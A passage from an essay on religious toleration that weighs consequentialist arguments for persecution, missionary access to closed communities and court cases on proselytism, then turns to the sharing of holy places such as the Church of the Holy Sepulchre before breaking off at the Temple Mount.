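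He concludes that infinity is a poor model of what believers mean, which is that salvation is incomparably better than any worldly good. He proposes modelling this with a finite number large enough to outweigh everything else. Another possibility is a ranking in which this world matters only when outcomes in the next are tied. In either model, no worldly loss matters once enforcement is expected to save one extra soul. Someone who finds this absurd could refuse to let tiny probabilities of huge rewards decide everything, and Duncan suggests that consequentialists explore such revisions. These would help with the sceptical official, but not with a devout one, whose p is not tiny.

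### Whether force can gain any souls

John Locke challenged the ΔC term of this calculation three centuries before Duncan wrote it down. In *Locke on Toleration*, Mack quotes the central argument of Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). Locke argues that saving religion consists in the inward persuasion of the mind, while a magistrate has only outward force, and that neither prison nor confiscation can change what a person judges to be true. If Locke is right, God will not save people who attend church only because of persecution, and the number of converts in ΔC is zero.

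The Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast answered Locke in 1690. Proast granted that force cannot produce belief directly, but said it could do so "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Augustine had said much the same nearly 1,300 years earlier. Locke replied that penalties for dissent would be badly aimed, because they fall on dissenters who have thought hard about religion and spare conformists who have never thought about it. Locke's third letter in the dispute fills 405 pages in his collected works, and he was writing a fourth when he died in 1704.

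The philosopher Jeremy Waldron largely sided with Proast on this point in 1988. People cannot believe on command, but their beliefs depend on what they read, hear and learn at school, and a government can control all of that by force. Waldron also noticed that Locke, in this argument, objects that persecution wastes the persecutor's effort, but he says little about the wrong done to the victims. If persecution worked, this argument would give the victims no grounds for complaint.

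Modern evidence gives Locke little support. In a 1999 survey that Duncan cites, 29 percent of East Germans said they believed in God, compared with 70 percent of West Germans. The communist government had closed religious schools, taught atheism in its own, kept committed believers out of most university courses and promoted a secular coming-of-age ceremony to rival confirmation, which became very popular. These policies probably explain only part of the gap, because people in the east already went to church less before the war. Harsher measures in the Soviet Union apparently achieved less, since 60 percent of Russians in the same round of surveys believed in God, not far below the 71 percent in western Europe. Still, it is hard to argue that decades of state pressure changed nobody's mind.

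Even if Locke were right about converts, his argument would not apply to the other part of ΔC. Silencing a heretic may keep a hundred of his listeners in the church, even if it does nothing for him, and their faith was never forced. This was Aquinas's main concern. He thought public debate about the faith was dangerous for simple people in countries without unbelievers, because their faith was firmer when they had never heard an alternative. Where unbelievers were already trying to undermine their faith, he wanted someone capable to respond.

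### Rival gods and rival persecutors

Everyone who has heard of Pascal's wager knows the objection that he might have bet on the wrong god. Duncan meets it by adding two gods to the calculation, one who saves only Muslims and one who saves everybody who is minimally decent, whatever they believe. In his example every citizen is either Christian or Muslim, so each person who becomes a Christian leaves Islam. If the Christian God exists, that person gains S, and if the Muslim God exists, he loses it. Let p_C, p_I and p_P be the probabilities of the Christian, Muslim and pluralist gods, and let Δd be the change in the number of decent people. Ignoring worldly costs, which salvation swamps, enforcing Christianity beats liberty exactly when

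(p_C − p_I) · ΔC > p_P · (−Δd)

The left side is the number of people gained, weighted by how much likelier the Christian God is than his rival. The right side accounts for people whom persecution might make indecent, since the pluralist god would reject them. If it makes nobody indecent, the right side is zero, and even the slightest difference between p_C and p_I is enough to settle which religion to enforce. Duncan's official may be 90 percent sure that there is no god, and give the Christian God a probability of six in a million and the Muslim one four in a million. She must still enforce Christianity if that gains a single soul. Stranger still, if persecution reliably drove people away from whichever religion it favoured, she should enforce Islam.

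The same reasoning applies to closely related denominations. By this calculation, an official who thinks Lutherans are even slightly more likely to be saved than Methodists will probably do best to enforce Lutheranism alone. Churches that unite against a common opponent may therefore split once they have to agree on whose teaching to impose.

Duncan opposes persecution. His conclusion holds only if the official judges by expected well-being alone, enforcement gains or keeps at least one believer on balance without making people less decent, and the official thinks one exclusive god even slightly more likely than his rivals. She can avoid the conclusion by giving every exclusive god a probability of zero, or by giving them all the same probability. Duncan himself prefers to say that we know nothing about who would be saved, in which case no probabilities apply and the worldly benefits of liberty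 justify it. He thinks it a serious defect in consequentialism that its case for religious liberty needs so much scepticism. A drafter has the further problem that no devout exclusivist will accept any of these positions.

The Huguenot philosopher Pierre Bayle, who had fled France for Rotterdam, gave a reply that devout people could use. In the late 1680s he published a long commentary on the words "compel them to come in". He argued that if Christ's command allows the true church to use force, every church that sincerely thinks itself true will claim the same permission, because each has only its own judgement to go by. Christians in every country would then persecute one another with a clear conscience, and Bayle concluded that Christ cannot have meant that.

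Schaff notes that even some of Calvin's friends feared that punishing Servetus so severely would encourage Catholics to persecute Protestants. Calvin had accepted Augustine's reading of the parable, and French bishops later used the same parable to justify Louis XIV's dragonnades, in which the king billeted soldiers on Calvinist households until they converted.

Duncan's formula can include Bayle's point. Suppose that enforcement gains a church 1,000 souls at home, but it loses 1,200 abroad because rival rulers retaliate. ΔC is then −200, so the more a believer values salvation, the stronger their reason to stop persecuting. Lewis suggests that even his Inquisitor might sign a treaty of toleration on such grounds.

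The argument from retaliation works only when rivals are able to retaliate. Augustine explained that the early Church invited people rather than compelling them because it was young and weak, and that it compelled them once it had the support of kings. Bayle also held that people must follow their conscience even when it is mistaken, and his critics pointed out that this would oblige a sincere persecutor to keep persecuting.

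### What walls can and cannot protect

Duncan's official governs one country in which everybody lives together. Her problem changes if communities live separately, because the souls that enforcement gains, ΔC, then fall into two groups. Some are members who would otherwise have left, and the rest are outsiders who would otherwise never have joined. A sealed community can keep many of those members by shutting out heretical preachers and books and by teaching the faith in its own schools from infancy, but these measures don't bring in outsiders.

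Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 souls in the earlier example were members and 300 were outsiders. The faithful now move to their own island, where the new border keeps all 700 in the fold without any violence. To gain the other 300, they would have to invade their neighbours. If p is still 0.001 and an invasion also costs a million units, it is worthwhile only when

S > 1,000,000 / (0.001 × 300) ≈ 3,333,000

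Separation more than triples the value a believer must place on salvation before she will persecute others. A believer who values salvation at two million units would persecute her neighbours in the mixed country but leaves them alone once she has an island. This is a real benefit, and it may apply to many people who worry mainly about their own children.

For anyone who thinks salvation incomparably good, 300 lost souls outweigh any worldly harm just as 1,000 did. The case for the settlement also weakens over time, because each generation born on the other islands adds more lost souls. Duncan points out that persecution can stop once a religion sustains itself, and cites the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which were brutal and left the region Catholic. If one invasion would save 300 people in each of ten generations, the threshold falls to about 333,000, which gives a believer who had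 made peace with her neighbours a reason to attack them.

The settlement only partly meets the universalist's concern for other people's salvation. It protects people already in her community but abandons those who had the bad luck to be born elsewhere. She may find abandoning them especially hard to defend, because most people's religion depends heavily on where they were born, and the settlement strengthens that dependence.

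Separate communities also protect their members' faith incompletely, because every proposal includes an exit right, the enforceable freedom of a member to leave. To someone who fears for members' souls, giving them free transport out looks like helping them toward damnation. Aquinas would have objected to the exit right, although his theory otherwise fits a sealed settlement surprisingly well. He would have left people who had never believed free to remain unbelievers, provided they didn't disturb the faithful, but he thought apostates had broken a promise that the authorities should make them keep.

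### Hope for outsiders and limits on force

A believer can relax if she thinks her neighbours may be saved within their own communities. Official teaching on this differs between faiths and has changed within some of them. In Duncan's calculation, this hope reduces concern less than one would expect, because even a 99 percent chance that God saves decent outsiders leaves a 1 percent chance that he does not, which is enough for the wager to apply. Believers seldom reason like that. Someone who trusts God to be fair to people who never heard the gospel may consider the matter settled without estimating a probability.

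Such trust can even be a reason against missionary work. In *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), Annie Dillard tells of an Eskimo hunter who asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had not known about God and sin. The priest says no. "Then why," the hunter asks, "did you tell me?" If ignorance excuses people, sealing the border might be the kindest thing a church could do for its neighbours. Missionaries usually reply that the gospel does people good in this life, or that ignorance excuses fewer people than the priest thinks.

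Other believers fear for outsiders but accept limits on what they may do about it. Schaff records in *A Plea for Religious Liberty. Castellio and Beza* that a pseudonymous book against persecuting heretics appeared in Basel in 1554, a month after Calvin's treatise. Sebastian Castellio, the scholar chiefly associated with the book, later wrote that to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine but to kill a man. His objection applies even if the doctrine is true and the killing would save others.

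Aquinas also accepted such a limit. He held that Christians should not take Jewish children from their parents to baptise them. He was answering the argument that these children were in danger of eternal death, and that it would be a sin to watch someone die without helping. He replied that a child belongs in its parents' care by natural law, and that nobody may break that law even to save the child from damnation, just as nobody may use violence to rescue a man whom a court has lawfully condemned. Duncan's official could not reason this way, because she believes that saving enough souls justifies breaking any rule.

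This is the most promising reply for a drafter, since it lets believers keep both their faith and their fear. In *Toleration in Conflict*, Forst describes toleration as accepting a practice because the reasons for doing so outweigh the objections, which remain. But the limits a group accepts on its own acts may be narrow. The man who protected Jewish parents also wanted stubborn heretics dead, so a drafter should ask which acts a group rules out, against whom, and whether it would keep to those limits when it could safely break them.

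Nearly all such limits restrict force rather than speech. Aquinas wanted believers to try to persuade unbelievers who had reached the age of reason, and Williams thought that warning the damned was part of religious freedom. A believer who has given up force but still fears for her neighbours will want to talk to them. An open settlement allows this, but a sealed one forbids it if the neighbours object.

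## Deciding whether missionaries may enter

Many believers would go and talk to their neighbours even if they did not fear for them, because they think God or their founder told them to. They can fulfil this duty without converting anyone, but they need people to listen, so somebody has to decide who may approach whom. Scriptures differ in how much they ask believers to approach others.

### What the scriptures ask of preachers

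Christian missionaries usually cite the Great Commission, Jesus's command in Matthew to make disciples of all nations. Taken literally, it orders them to succeed as well as to try. Other biblical passages ask only for the attempt. In the Book of Ezekiel, God makes the prophet a watchman and holds him responsible if he fails to warn a wicked man, who then dies in his sin. If the man ignores his warning, Ezekiel has still saved himself. Earlier in Matthew, Jesus tells the disciples to leave any house or town that will not listen and to shake its dust off their feet. A preacher who follows that instruction needs the town to let him in once, but has no claim to stay. A plan for separate communities could accommodate the First Letter of Peter even more easily, since it tells Christians to be ready with an answer for anyone who asks about their hope.

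Muslims call preaching to outsiders *da'wa*, which means invitation. The Qur'an tells Muhammad to do it with wisdom and good counsel, and to argue courteously. If his hearers turn away, his duty is only to deliver the message. Another verse calls for a community "from among you" that invites people to the good. Many jurists take this to mean that if enough Muslims do the inviting, the rest are excused, but if nobody does, everyone who could have is at fault. A closed island could therefore trouble Muslims who never planned to go there.

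In the early Buddhist account, the Buddha sends out his monks because some people have "little dust in their eyes" and will be lost if they never hear the teaching. Yet in the same tradition, he hesitates to teach at all until a god begs him to. In Theravada countries laypeople still formally request a sermon, and the monastic code forbids monks to teach people who show disrespect, for instance by keeping their umbrellas up. A monastery in this tradition could probably accept a rule that admits teachers only by invitation.

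Believers who share a scripture may still disagree about whether they must seek converts. For Muslims, the best evidence is Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2013), based on interviews with more than 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries. In most countries, at least half said Muslims have a religious duty to try to convert others, but the share varied widely. It was 96 percent in Afghanistan, 88 percent in Egypt, 52 percent in Lebanon and 31 percent in Indonesia, which then had the world's largest Muslim population. People who prayed several times a day were generally more likely to accept the duty. In Lebanon, 63 percent of them did, compared with 33 percent of those who prayed less. If a community sends its more observant members to negotiate, they may insist on access for missionaries that many other members do not care about.

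The survey is old, and "try to convert" could mean anything from knocking on doors to setting a good example. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. Barna, a Christian polling firm, surveyed about a thousand practising Christians in the United States in 2018. Nearly all agreed that being a witness about Jesus is part of their faith. But 47 percent of the millennials among them agreed, at least somewhat, that it is wrong to share one's beliefs with someone of another faith in the hope of converting them.

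### Why a closed border stops the duty itself

A sealed settlement like the Slate Star Codex proposal prevents missionaries from preaching across the border at all, whereas a ban on force rules out only one method of spreading a faith. A drafter might reply that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so a missionary who cannot preach beyond a closed border breaks no duty. This is a fair answer to a believer who finds the border already closed, but a poor one to a church deciding whether to sign, because the church would be helping to close it. Similarly, a debtor who gives away his money the night before payment is due cannot excuse himself by saying he has none. Some groups may therefore live peacefully under a sealed settlement that others imposed on them, yet refuse in good conscience to sign one.

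Much also depends on how many people a church has a duty to reach. A few open islands are enough if it only has to preach to some people, but if it must offer the gospel to every person alive, each closed island leaves part of that duty undone.

### The case for keeping missionaries out

A householder can turn a missionary away without affecting anyone else, but if any householder may let him in, the village cannot keep him out. When a villager converts, her neighbours lose someone who used to marry, mourn and hold festivals with them.

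Anyone who thinks of religion as private belief will find this loss hard to see. Spinner-Halev (2005), in *Hinduism, Christianity, and Liberal Religious Toleration*, argues that liberal ideas of religious freedom grew out of Protestantism, in which people follow their own consciences in joining or leaving churches. A Hindu may believe whatever she likes, even that the gods do not exist, because what makes her a Hindu is her rites and social rules, many of which she shares with family and neighbours. Hinduism historically sought no converts and demanded little of outsiders. Many Hindus were outraged when British missionaries tried to convert them in the nineteenth century, and Spinner-Halev sees the quarrel as a clash between two conceptions of religion. Protestants thought everyone should be free to persuade and to choose, while Hindus accepted that people are born into different religions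 and wondered why Christians could not do the same.

A drafter who makes conversion the centre of religious freedom has thus already taken the missionary's side. But Spinner-Halev does not recommend simply taking the other side. Hindus' tolerance of other communities did little for women and Dalits (the castes once called untouchable) within their own. He points out that Dalits who convert are usually still treated as Dalits, and that they are not supposed to receive the affirmative action open to Hindu Dalits. India's Supreme Court has since confirmed part of this disadvantage. In July 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026), it refused to reconsider its ruling that people who leave Hinduism, Sikhism or Buddhism for another religion lose their Scheduled Caste status. A Dalit may have both more to gain and more to lose from hearing a missionary than anyone else in the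 village, yet a rule that lets the village elders refuse contact for everyone also lets them refuse it for him.

The legal scholar Makau Mutua objects to missions in order to defend African religions, which have suffered far more from them. *Limitations on Religious Rights* (1996) argues that the planned displacement of these religions went beyond legitimate advocacy and amounted to cultural genocide. *Returning to My Roots* (1999) adds that modern African states continued to displace them, often for the benefit of Christianity or Islam. *Proselytism and Cultural Integrity* (2004) questions whether a right to proselytise makes sense when it presumes a marketplace of religions.

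An example shows why the marketplace worries him. Two islands have 1,000 adults each and the same right to send preachers, but only one has a religion that seeks converts. Suppose its preachers win over 1 percent of the remaining adherents of the other island's religion every year. Ignoring births, deaths and returns, about 605 are left after fifty years and 366 after a hundred. The second religion can only lose members, even though nobody has used force and both islands follow the same rules.

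Much of Mutua's charge concerns missions backed by governments. A ban on force between communities would remove that advantage, but missions would still have their money, clinics and schools. However, African preachers did much of the work of spreading Christianity in Africa. The historian Lamin Sanneh argued that translating the Bible into African languages gave Africans control over the new religion and strengthened their own cultures. Treating all African converts as victims overlooks what they did with the faith after they adopted it. Still, someone who keeps the old shrine and has no successor would find little comfort in Sanneh's argument.

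### Courts that separate proper from improper persuasion

If unequal power is the problem, a settlement might allow preaching but forbid its abuse. Greece tried something like this under the dictator Ioannis Metaxas, who made proselytism a crime in 1938. The law covered attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety.

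Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness from Crete, was one of many people prosecuted under Greece's ban on proselytism. Police arrested him more than sixty times. In March 1986 he and his wife called on Georgia Kyriakaki, whose husband was the cantor of a local Orthodox church, and talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes. Her husband told the police. A court convicted the couple of exploiting Kyriakaki's inexperience and low intellect, and an appeal court upheld Kokkinakis's conviction because he had analysed scripture so skilfully that she could not answer him. Kyriakaki testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

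In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights found that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism had violated his religious freedom. The judges reasoned that this freedom includes a right to try to convince one's neighbour, since otherwise the freedom to change religion would probably be "a dead letter". This part of their argument rests on the hearer's interest as much as the preacher's. They distinguished Christian witness from improper proselytism, such as offering material advantages to win members or putting pressure on people in distress, but declined to give a general definition of the latter. They left the Greek law standing and objected that the Greek courts had repeated its wording without showing what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

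The court then heard a harder case, involving three Pentecostal air force officers who had preached to airmen under their command and to civilians. The Council of Europe's *Larissis and Others v. Greece* describes talking to others about the faith as a duty of their church. In the 1998 judgment, which the Swedish legal site lagen.nu reproduces, the judges accepted the penalties for preaching to the airmen but not those for preaching to civilians. An airman finds it hard to walk away from a superior officer, so a conversation that would be harmless elsewhere can become harassment. One of the civilians, Anastassia Zounara, was distressed about her marriage, but she had sought the officers out and was later able to break with their church.

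One airman had told the Greek appeal court that he began the religious discussions himself and felt no pressure to join. The Strasbourg judges still concluded that he must have felt constrained to some extent. They may have been right, since he was speaking about officers who outranked him. But if judges can overrule a hearer's own account of his consent, they can doubt almost any convert's testimony. Judge Nicolas Valticos, the Greek member of the court, went much further in his dissent, calling any deliberate attempt to change someone's religion improper, however peaceful. On that view, a missionary could exchange opinions with people but not try to convert them.

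The Bulgarian town of Shumen came closer to refusing contact in 2016, when it banned religious propaganda at people's homes after complaints about Jehovah's Witnesses, according to Introvigne's *ECHR upholds Jehovah's Witnesses' right to preach door to door* (2026). In June 2026 the European Court ruled against the town. According to the translated extracts in Religion Clause's *European Court of Human Rights Rules in Favor of Jehovah's Witnesses* (2026), the judges accepted that residents have a right to respect for their homes, but held that exposure to religious ideas one does not share cannot by itself justify a general ban on peaceful missionary work.

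This would rule out a sealed settlement if it applied to one, but it may not, because Shumen is an ordinary town whose residents never agreed to live without visitors. An island whose adult members all chose to live without visitors has a stronger claim to keep missionaries out, at least until their children grow up.

India's constitution protects a right to "propagate" religion, but in 1977 the Supreme Court held that this means a right to explain one's beliefs, not to convert somebody else. It upheld two state laws against conversion by force, fraud or inducement. D'Souza (2026), a critic of such laws, counted them in 13 states by August 2026 and complained in *6 years* that the Supreme Court had still not ruled on a challenge filed six years earlier. *Maharashtra's Anti-Conversion Law Challenged In Bombay High Court* (Benwal, 2026) reports a separate challenge to an Act that Maharashtra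 passed this year. In late October the Supreme Court took up a petition against the Chhattisgarh law, which it would hear together with challenges from Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan (Hindustan Times, 2026). The 1977 judgment remains the main authority for now.

Karnataka's Act of 2022 shows how far a ban on improper means of conversion can reach. Hirehalli (2026), in *Congress dilemma over Karnataka’s anti-conversion Act*, explains that the Act was still in force in late November, more than three years after the state's cabinet decided to repeal it. It punishes conversion by "allurement", which includes gifts, jobs and free education, usually with three to five years in prison. People who intend to convert must declare it. Certain people other than the convert may file a complaint, and the accused must then prove that the conversion was lawful.

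The Greek and Indian lists of forbidden means look much alike, but how a missionary fares depends more on the rules about complaints and proof. In a Greek case, the European Court expected evidence that the preacher had done something wrong, whereas Karnataka puts the burden of proof on the preacher. *MP Freedom Of Religion Act* (Jain, 2026) describes an unusual prosecution in Madhya Pradesh, where the authorities accused a man, reportedly a Hindu himself, of forcing a family to convert to Islam. The Supreme Court halted the proceedings in July.

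Rules against inducement create another difficulty because many believers have a duty to feed and teach the poor as well as to preach. Kokkinakis complained that because the Greek law listed "material assistance", people could be punished for acts that any religion would prescribe. A settlement could let a mission run a school or clinic as long as it serves everyone on the same terms and attaches no religious condition. Grateful patients might still listen more kindly to the people who cured them, and probably no rule could prevent that.

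### Peoples who cannot give consent in advance

In all these cases, we assume that a hearer can meet a missionary and then send him away. In November 2018, a 26-year-old American missionary, John Allen Chau, paid fishermen to take him to North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. The Sentinelese, who live there, have shot at most people who come near, and Indian law forbids anyone to approach. Chau called out to them that Jesus loved them. A boy shot an arrow that hit Chau's Bible. Chau went back the next day, and the fishermen later saw islanders burying his body on the beach.

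Chau risked the islanders' lives as well as his own, because peoples who have lived apart for generations often have little immunity to common infections. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took six Sentinelese to Port Blair, where they quickly fell ill. The two adults died, and he sent the four children home, where they may have spread the infection. Chau's supporters said that he had been vaccinated and had quarantined. These precautions would have lowered the risk, but he had no right to decide for the islanders how much risk was acceptable.

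Chau could not have asked the Sentinelese for permission either. To consent to a missionary's visit, they would have to know what he wants to tell them and what diseases he might give them, and somebody would have to visit to explain this. Their arrows are fairly good evidence that they want strangers to leave, but not that they reject Christianity, which they have probably never heard of. Chau thought someone had to go because they hadn't heard of it.

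Since 1987 Brazil's policy has been to leave isolated peoples alone unless they seek contact or face an emergency. The case of the Zo'é in the northern Amazon shows why. An American evangelical organisation, the New Tribes Mission, settled among them in the 1980s, and dozens of Zo'é died of influenza, malaria and other diseases. The government removed the missionaries in 1991. Some missions have since looked for ways round the policy. In July 2025 the *Guardian* and the Brazilian newspaper *O Globo* reported that solar-powered devices playing Bible messages in Portuguese and Spanish had turned up among the Korubo in the Javari Valley, near the territory of people who still avoid contact. Anyone who carries such a device there could bring disease, and the recording may draw isolated people towards villages where they could fall ill.

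Missionaries can fairly object that outsiders who leave the Sentinelese alone also make a decision for them, and that children on the island will grow up without medicine as well as without the gospel. The exit rules in separate-community proposals fail here too, since a government teacher sent to tell those children about other islands would carry the same germs as a preacher. But a death from measles is irreversible, and waiting leaves open the chance that the islanders will approach outsiders themselves. Until they do, a ban on entry is the only defensible rule, even in a settlement that is otherwise open. A missionary who cares only about fulfilling her own duty can accept the ban more easily than one who believes every islander who dies unconverted is lost.

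### Four rules for access

For everyone else, a drafter has at least four rules to choose from.

| Rule | What the missionary gains | What it costs the closed community | Who decides that a hearer has consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | A chance to reach everyone, including people who would never have asked | Unwanted visits and a steady risk of losing members | The hearer, with a court to review complaints |
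| Access by invitation | A hearing wherever somebody will host her | Little if only leaders may invite, much more if any household may | Whoever has the power to invite |
| Contact only with adults who ask | A few willing listeners | Some members, and full control over what adults hear | The adult, with an outside official to check for pressure |
| Ban | Nothing beyond prayer and example | Members who would have liked to listen lose the chance | Nobody, because the community has refused for all its members |

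Full access needs rules of conduct, and churches have already written some. In 2011 the World Council of Churches, the Vatican's council for interreligious dialogue and the World Evangelical Alliance published *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World*. Together these bodies represent most of the world's Christians. They reject violence, deception and the exploitation of poverty, and ask that people have enough time to reflect before they change religion. A drafter could turn most of this into treaty terms without asking the churches to accept anything new. The Greek cases suggest it would be useful to add a rule that missionaries must say at the start who they are. Kyriakaki testified that she would not have let the couple in if she had known they were Jehovah's Witnesses.

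The code is voluntary, however, and it limits only how Christians preach. It also states that they must keep bearing witness where the law hinders or forbids it. A church could therefore sign a treaty with strict rules of conduct and still cite the code as a reason to reject a ban.

The effect of admitting missionaries by invitation depends on who may invite them. Elders with sole control over invitations will seldom ask for someone who could draw people away from their temple, but if any household may invite, one curious family can give missionaries access to the whole island. Requiring permits would also restrict casual conversation, since a trader visiting a neighbouring island would need one before mentioning her faith over lunch. In *Ossewaarde v. Russia* (2023), the case of a Baptist fined for holding Bible meetings at home without notifying the authorities, the European Court of Human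 Rights objected to new Russian restrictions on missionary work. In passages quoted by Religion Clause (2023), the judges complained that prior authorisation makes spontaneous religious discussion impossible.

Limiting contact to adults who ask protects children and spares everyone else unwanted visits. It suits a Christian who follows First Peter much better than one who follows the Great Commission. But people can't ask about a religion they have never heard of, and asking may be dangerous where neighbours watch or where the local religion punishes people for leaving. A settlement with exit offices could keep a reading room in each one, where any religious group could leave books and an address. An adult could go in without telling anyone why, and a neutral official could check that she came freely before arranging a meeting. The community could no longer keep adults ignorant of other religions,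 but it would still have no preachers in its streets.

The instruction about dust suggests that a closed community could also agree to hear each missionary faith once in a generation, at a public meeting that adults may skip, and then send the speakers home. This would satisfy a believer who thinks, like Ezekiel's watchman, that her duty is done once she has given the warning. It would also assure an insular group that she has to leave by a set date. Neither side would like the arrangement much, and a group that wants its neighbours to convert would soon try to enter again.

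## Dividing or sharing holy places

A pilgrim may cross a border to pray at a tomb on other people's island, without trying to convert them. She does not mind what they believe as long as they let her in. Her claim to a particular place may be the most modest of the five kinds of commitment, but the drafter of a plan cannot satisfy it by offering other land, however plentiful or attractive, because Abraham's tomb isn't there.

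### Why one hill will not do for another

In *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), the political scientist Ron Hassner writes that believers expect to communicate with God or the gods at a holy place, hope for blessings or healing from a divine presence there, and find the order of the world reflected in its design. The more strongly a group expects these things of a site, the more central the site is to that group. Some Jews leave written prayers between the stones of the Western Wall in Jerusalem because they believe God's presence is more intense there than elsewhere.

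Hassner argues that holy places are indivisible. Believers see a sacred place as a whole, so half of it is worth much less to them than half the value of the whole. Its boundaries are clear, because people must know where the rules about purity and behaviour begin, so there is no vague outer zone to trade away. It has no substitute, because believers think that God chose this spot or that an important event happened there.

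An invented example shows why this leads to fighting. Two groups each value a whole shrine at 100 and half of it at 10. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the shrine and loses 20 from the fighting whether it wins or not, so the expected value of fighting is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. Both would rather fight than divide the building. But if each could have the whole shrine on alternate days and valued that at 45, both would prefer alternating to fighting, even though neither thinks the shrine itself can be divided.

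Religions also provide partial substitutes. Hassner describes how communities build local houses of worship that echo a distant original, so a Jew can pray in any synagogue and a Sikh in any gurdwara. But these buildings face the original or copy its features, and probably do little to weaken attachment to it. A rival site can work better if believers think it may be the real one. Protestant churches have no share in Jerusalem's Church of the Holy Sepulchre, and since the late nineteenth century many Protestants have prayed at the Garden Tomb outside the city walls because they think Jesus may have been buried there.

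The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts that shrines are generally indivisible but disagrees about territory. A shrine has definite edges, whereas a holy land is largely an idea that may bear little resemblance to the disputed land, so believers can keep the idea intact while their government gives up some of the land. Israeli governments had proclaimed since 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there. Sosis also notes that Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers during the first Gulf War, with dog tags that read "Protestant B". The Gaza withdrawal shows that a state can divide sacred land, but many of the settlers objected to being removed.

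### What happens when someone offers money

Drafters who cannot give each community its own holy place may consider offering compensation. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to such offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students; half of the students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises, but the researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who refused any trade, however much their people would gain. Of the settlers, 46 percent were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Of the students, 54 percent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. Around 80 percent of the refugees were absolutists about the right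 of return.

Each group considered two hypothetical peace deals. The researchers randomly gave a third of the participants the basic deal, a third the same deal with a material benefit, and a third the basic deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Half of the six deals went as follows:

| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Two states, with Palestinians giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
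| Settlers | Two states, with Israel giving up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorbing no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for a hundred years | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return |
| Refugees | Two states, with Palestinians recognising the Jewish people's right to Israel and refugees settling only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

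The researchers asked students and settlers how much anger or disgust they felt at the deal, and refugees how much joy they would feel on hearing of a suicide attack. They also asked participants to predict how much their own people would support violence against the deal.

The material benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased outrage and support for violence among absolutists. A symbolic concession reduced both among absolutists. It multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by 0.518, so if 20 in 100 would have reacted that strongly to the basic deal, about 11 would after the concession. It multiplied the odds of joy at a suicide attack by 0.519 among absolutist refugees, and the odds of intense support for violence by 0.25 among absolutist settlers.

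The researchers attribute this to a moral rule against measuring sacred things on the same scale as ordinary ones. A bigger payment makes the measuring more obvious and so more offensive. When the adversary concedes a sacred claim of its own, no price is set, and both sides lose something of the same kind. Participants did not think such a concession made the deal more likely to succeed. In a 2006 interview that Ginges and colleagues quote, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad wanted Israel to apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, "and then we can talk" about negotiating over the right of return.

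These findings bear only indirectly on shrines. Only one of the six deals concerned Jerusalem, and it covered sovereignty over half the city, not who could pray where. Only the students considered it, and the paper reports that symbolic concessions reduced their anger but not their support for violence. The groups were also fairly small, with about ninety absolutist settlers considering each version of a deal. Nobody had to give anything up, and Sosis points out that people who talk of dying for sacred land seldom act on it. Earlier laboratory work, mostly with North American students, had found people so ready to adjust their sacred values that some psychologists called them "pseudosacred".

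The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Scott Atran, one of the researchers, as writing that material offers could also backfire in work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The effect appeared even over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. But this evidence comes from the same research group, and a replication by sceptics would be more convincing. For now, a drafter has good reason not to offer a payment in exchange for a shrine, though she can still put money for its roof into a separate budget.

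### The Church of the Holy Sepulchre

Six churches share the building in Jerusalem where most Christians believe Jesus died and rose. The Greek Orthodox, Roman Catholics and Armenians control most of it, and the Copts, Ethiopians and Syriac Orthodox have more limited rights. After centuries of brawls and lobbying, Ottoman decrees of 1757 and 1852 froze each church's possessions and privileges. British, Jordanian and Israeli governments have largely kept this arrangement, called the Status Quo.

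The arrangement at the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem divides both space and time among several Christian churches. Each church has its own chapels, altars and lamps, and the three largest take turns holding services at the tomb during the night. All three must agree to any changes to the common areas. Two Muslim families look after the key and the door, so no church can lock the others out.

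The arrangement has lasted because it doesn't require anyone to accept that a rival's claim is just. It works badly when the building needs work, because repairing or even sweeping a spot can count as evidence of owning it. An earthquake damaged the church in 1927, and twenty years later the British propped up the shrine over the tomb with iron girders. The churches began a full restoration only in 2016, the year after Israeli police briefly closed the shrine as unsafe. On the roof, where Copts and Ethiopians dispute a monastery, a Coptic monk moved his chair into the shade in 2002. The Ethiopians took this as a claim to territory, and the fight that followed put eleven people in hospital.

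### The Temple Mount, or al-Haram al-Sharif

Jews believe their two Temples stood on the platform in Jerusalem known as the Temple Mount or Haram al-Sharif, and Muslims believe Muhammad ascended to heaven from it. After Israel captured it in 1967, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left its daily administration to the Waqf, an Islamic trust backed by Jordan, while Israel controlled security. Jews and Christians could visit but not pray there.

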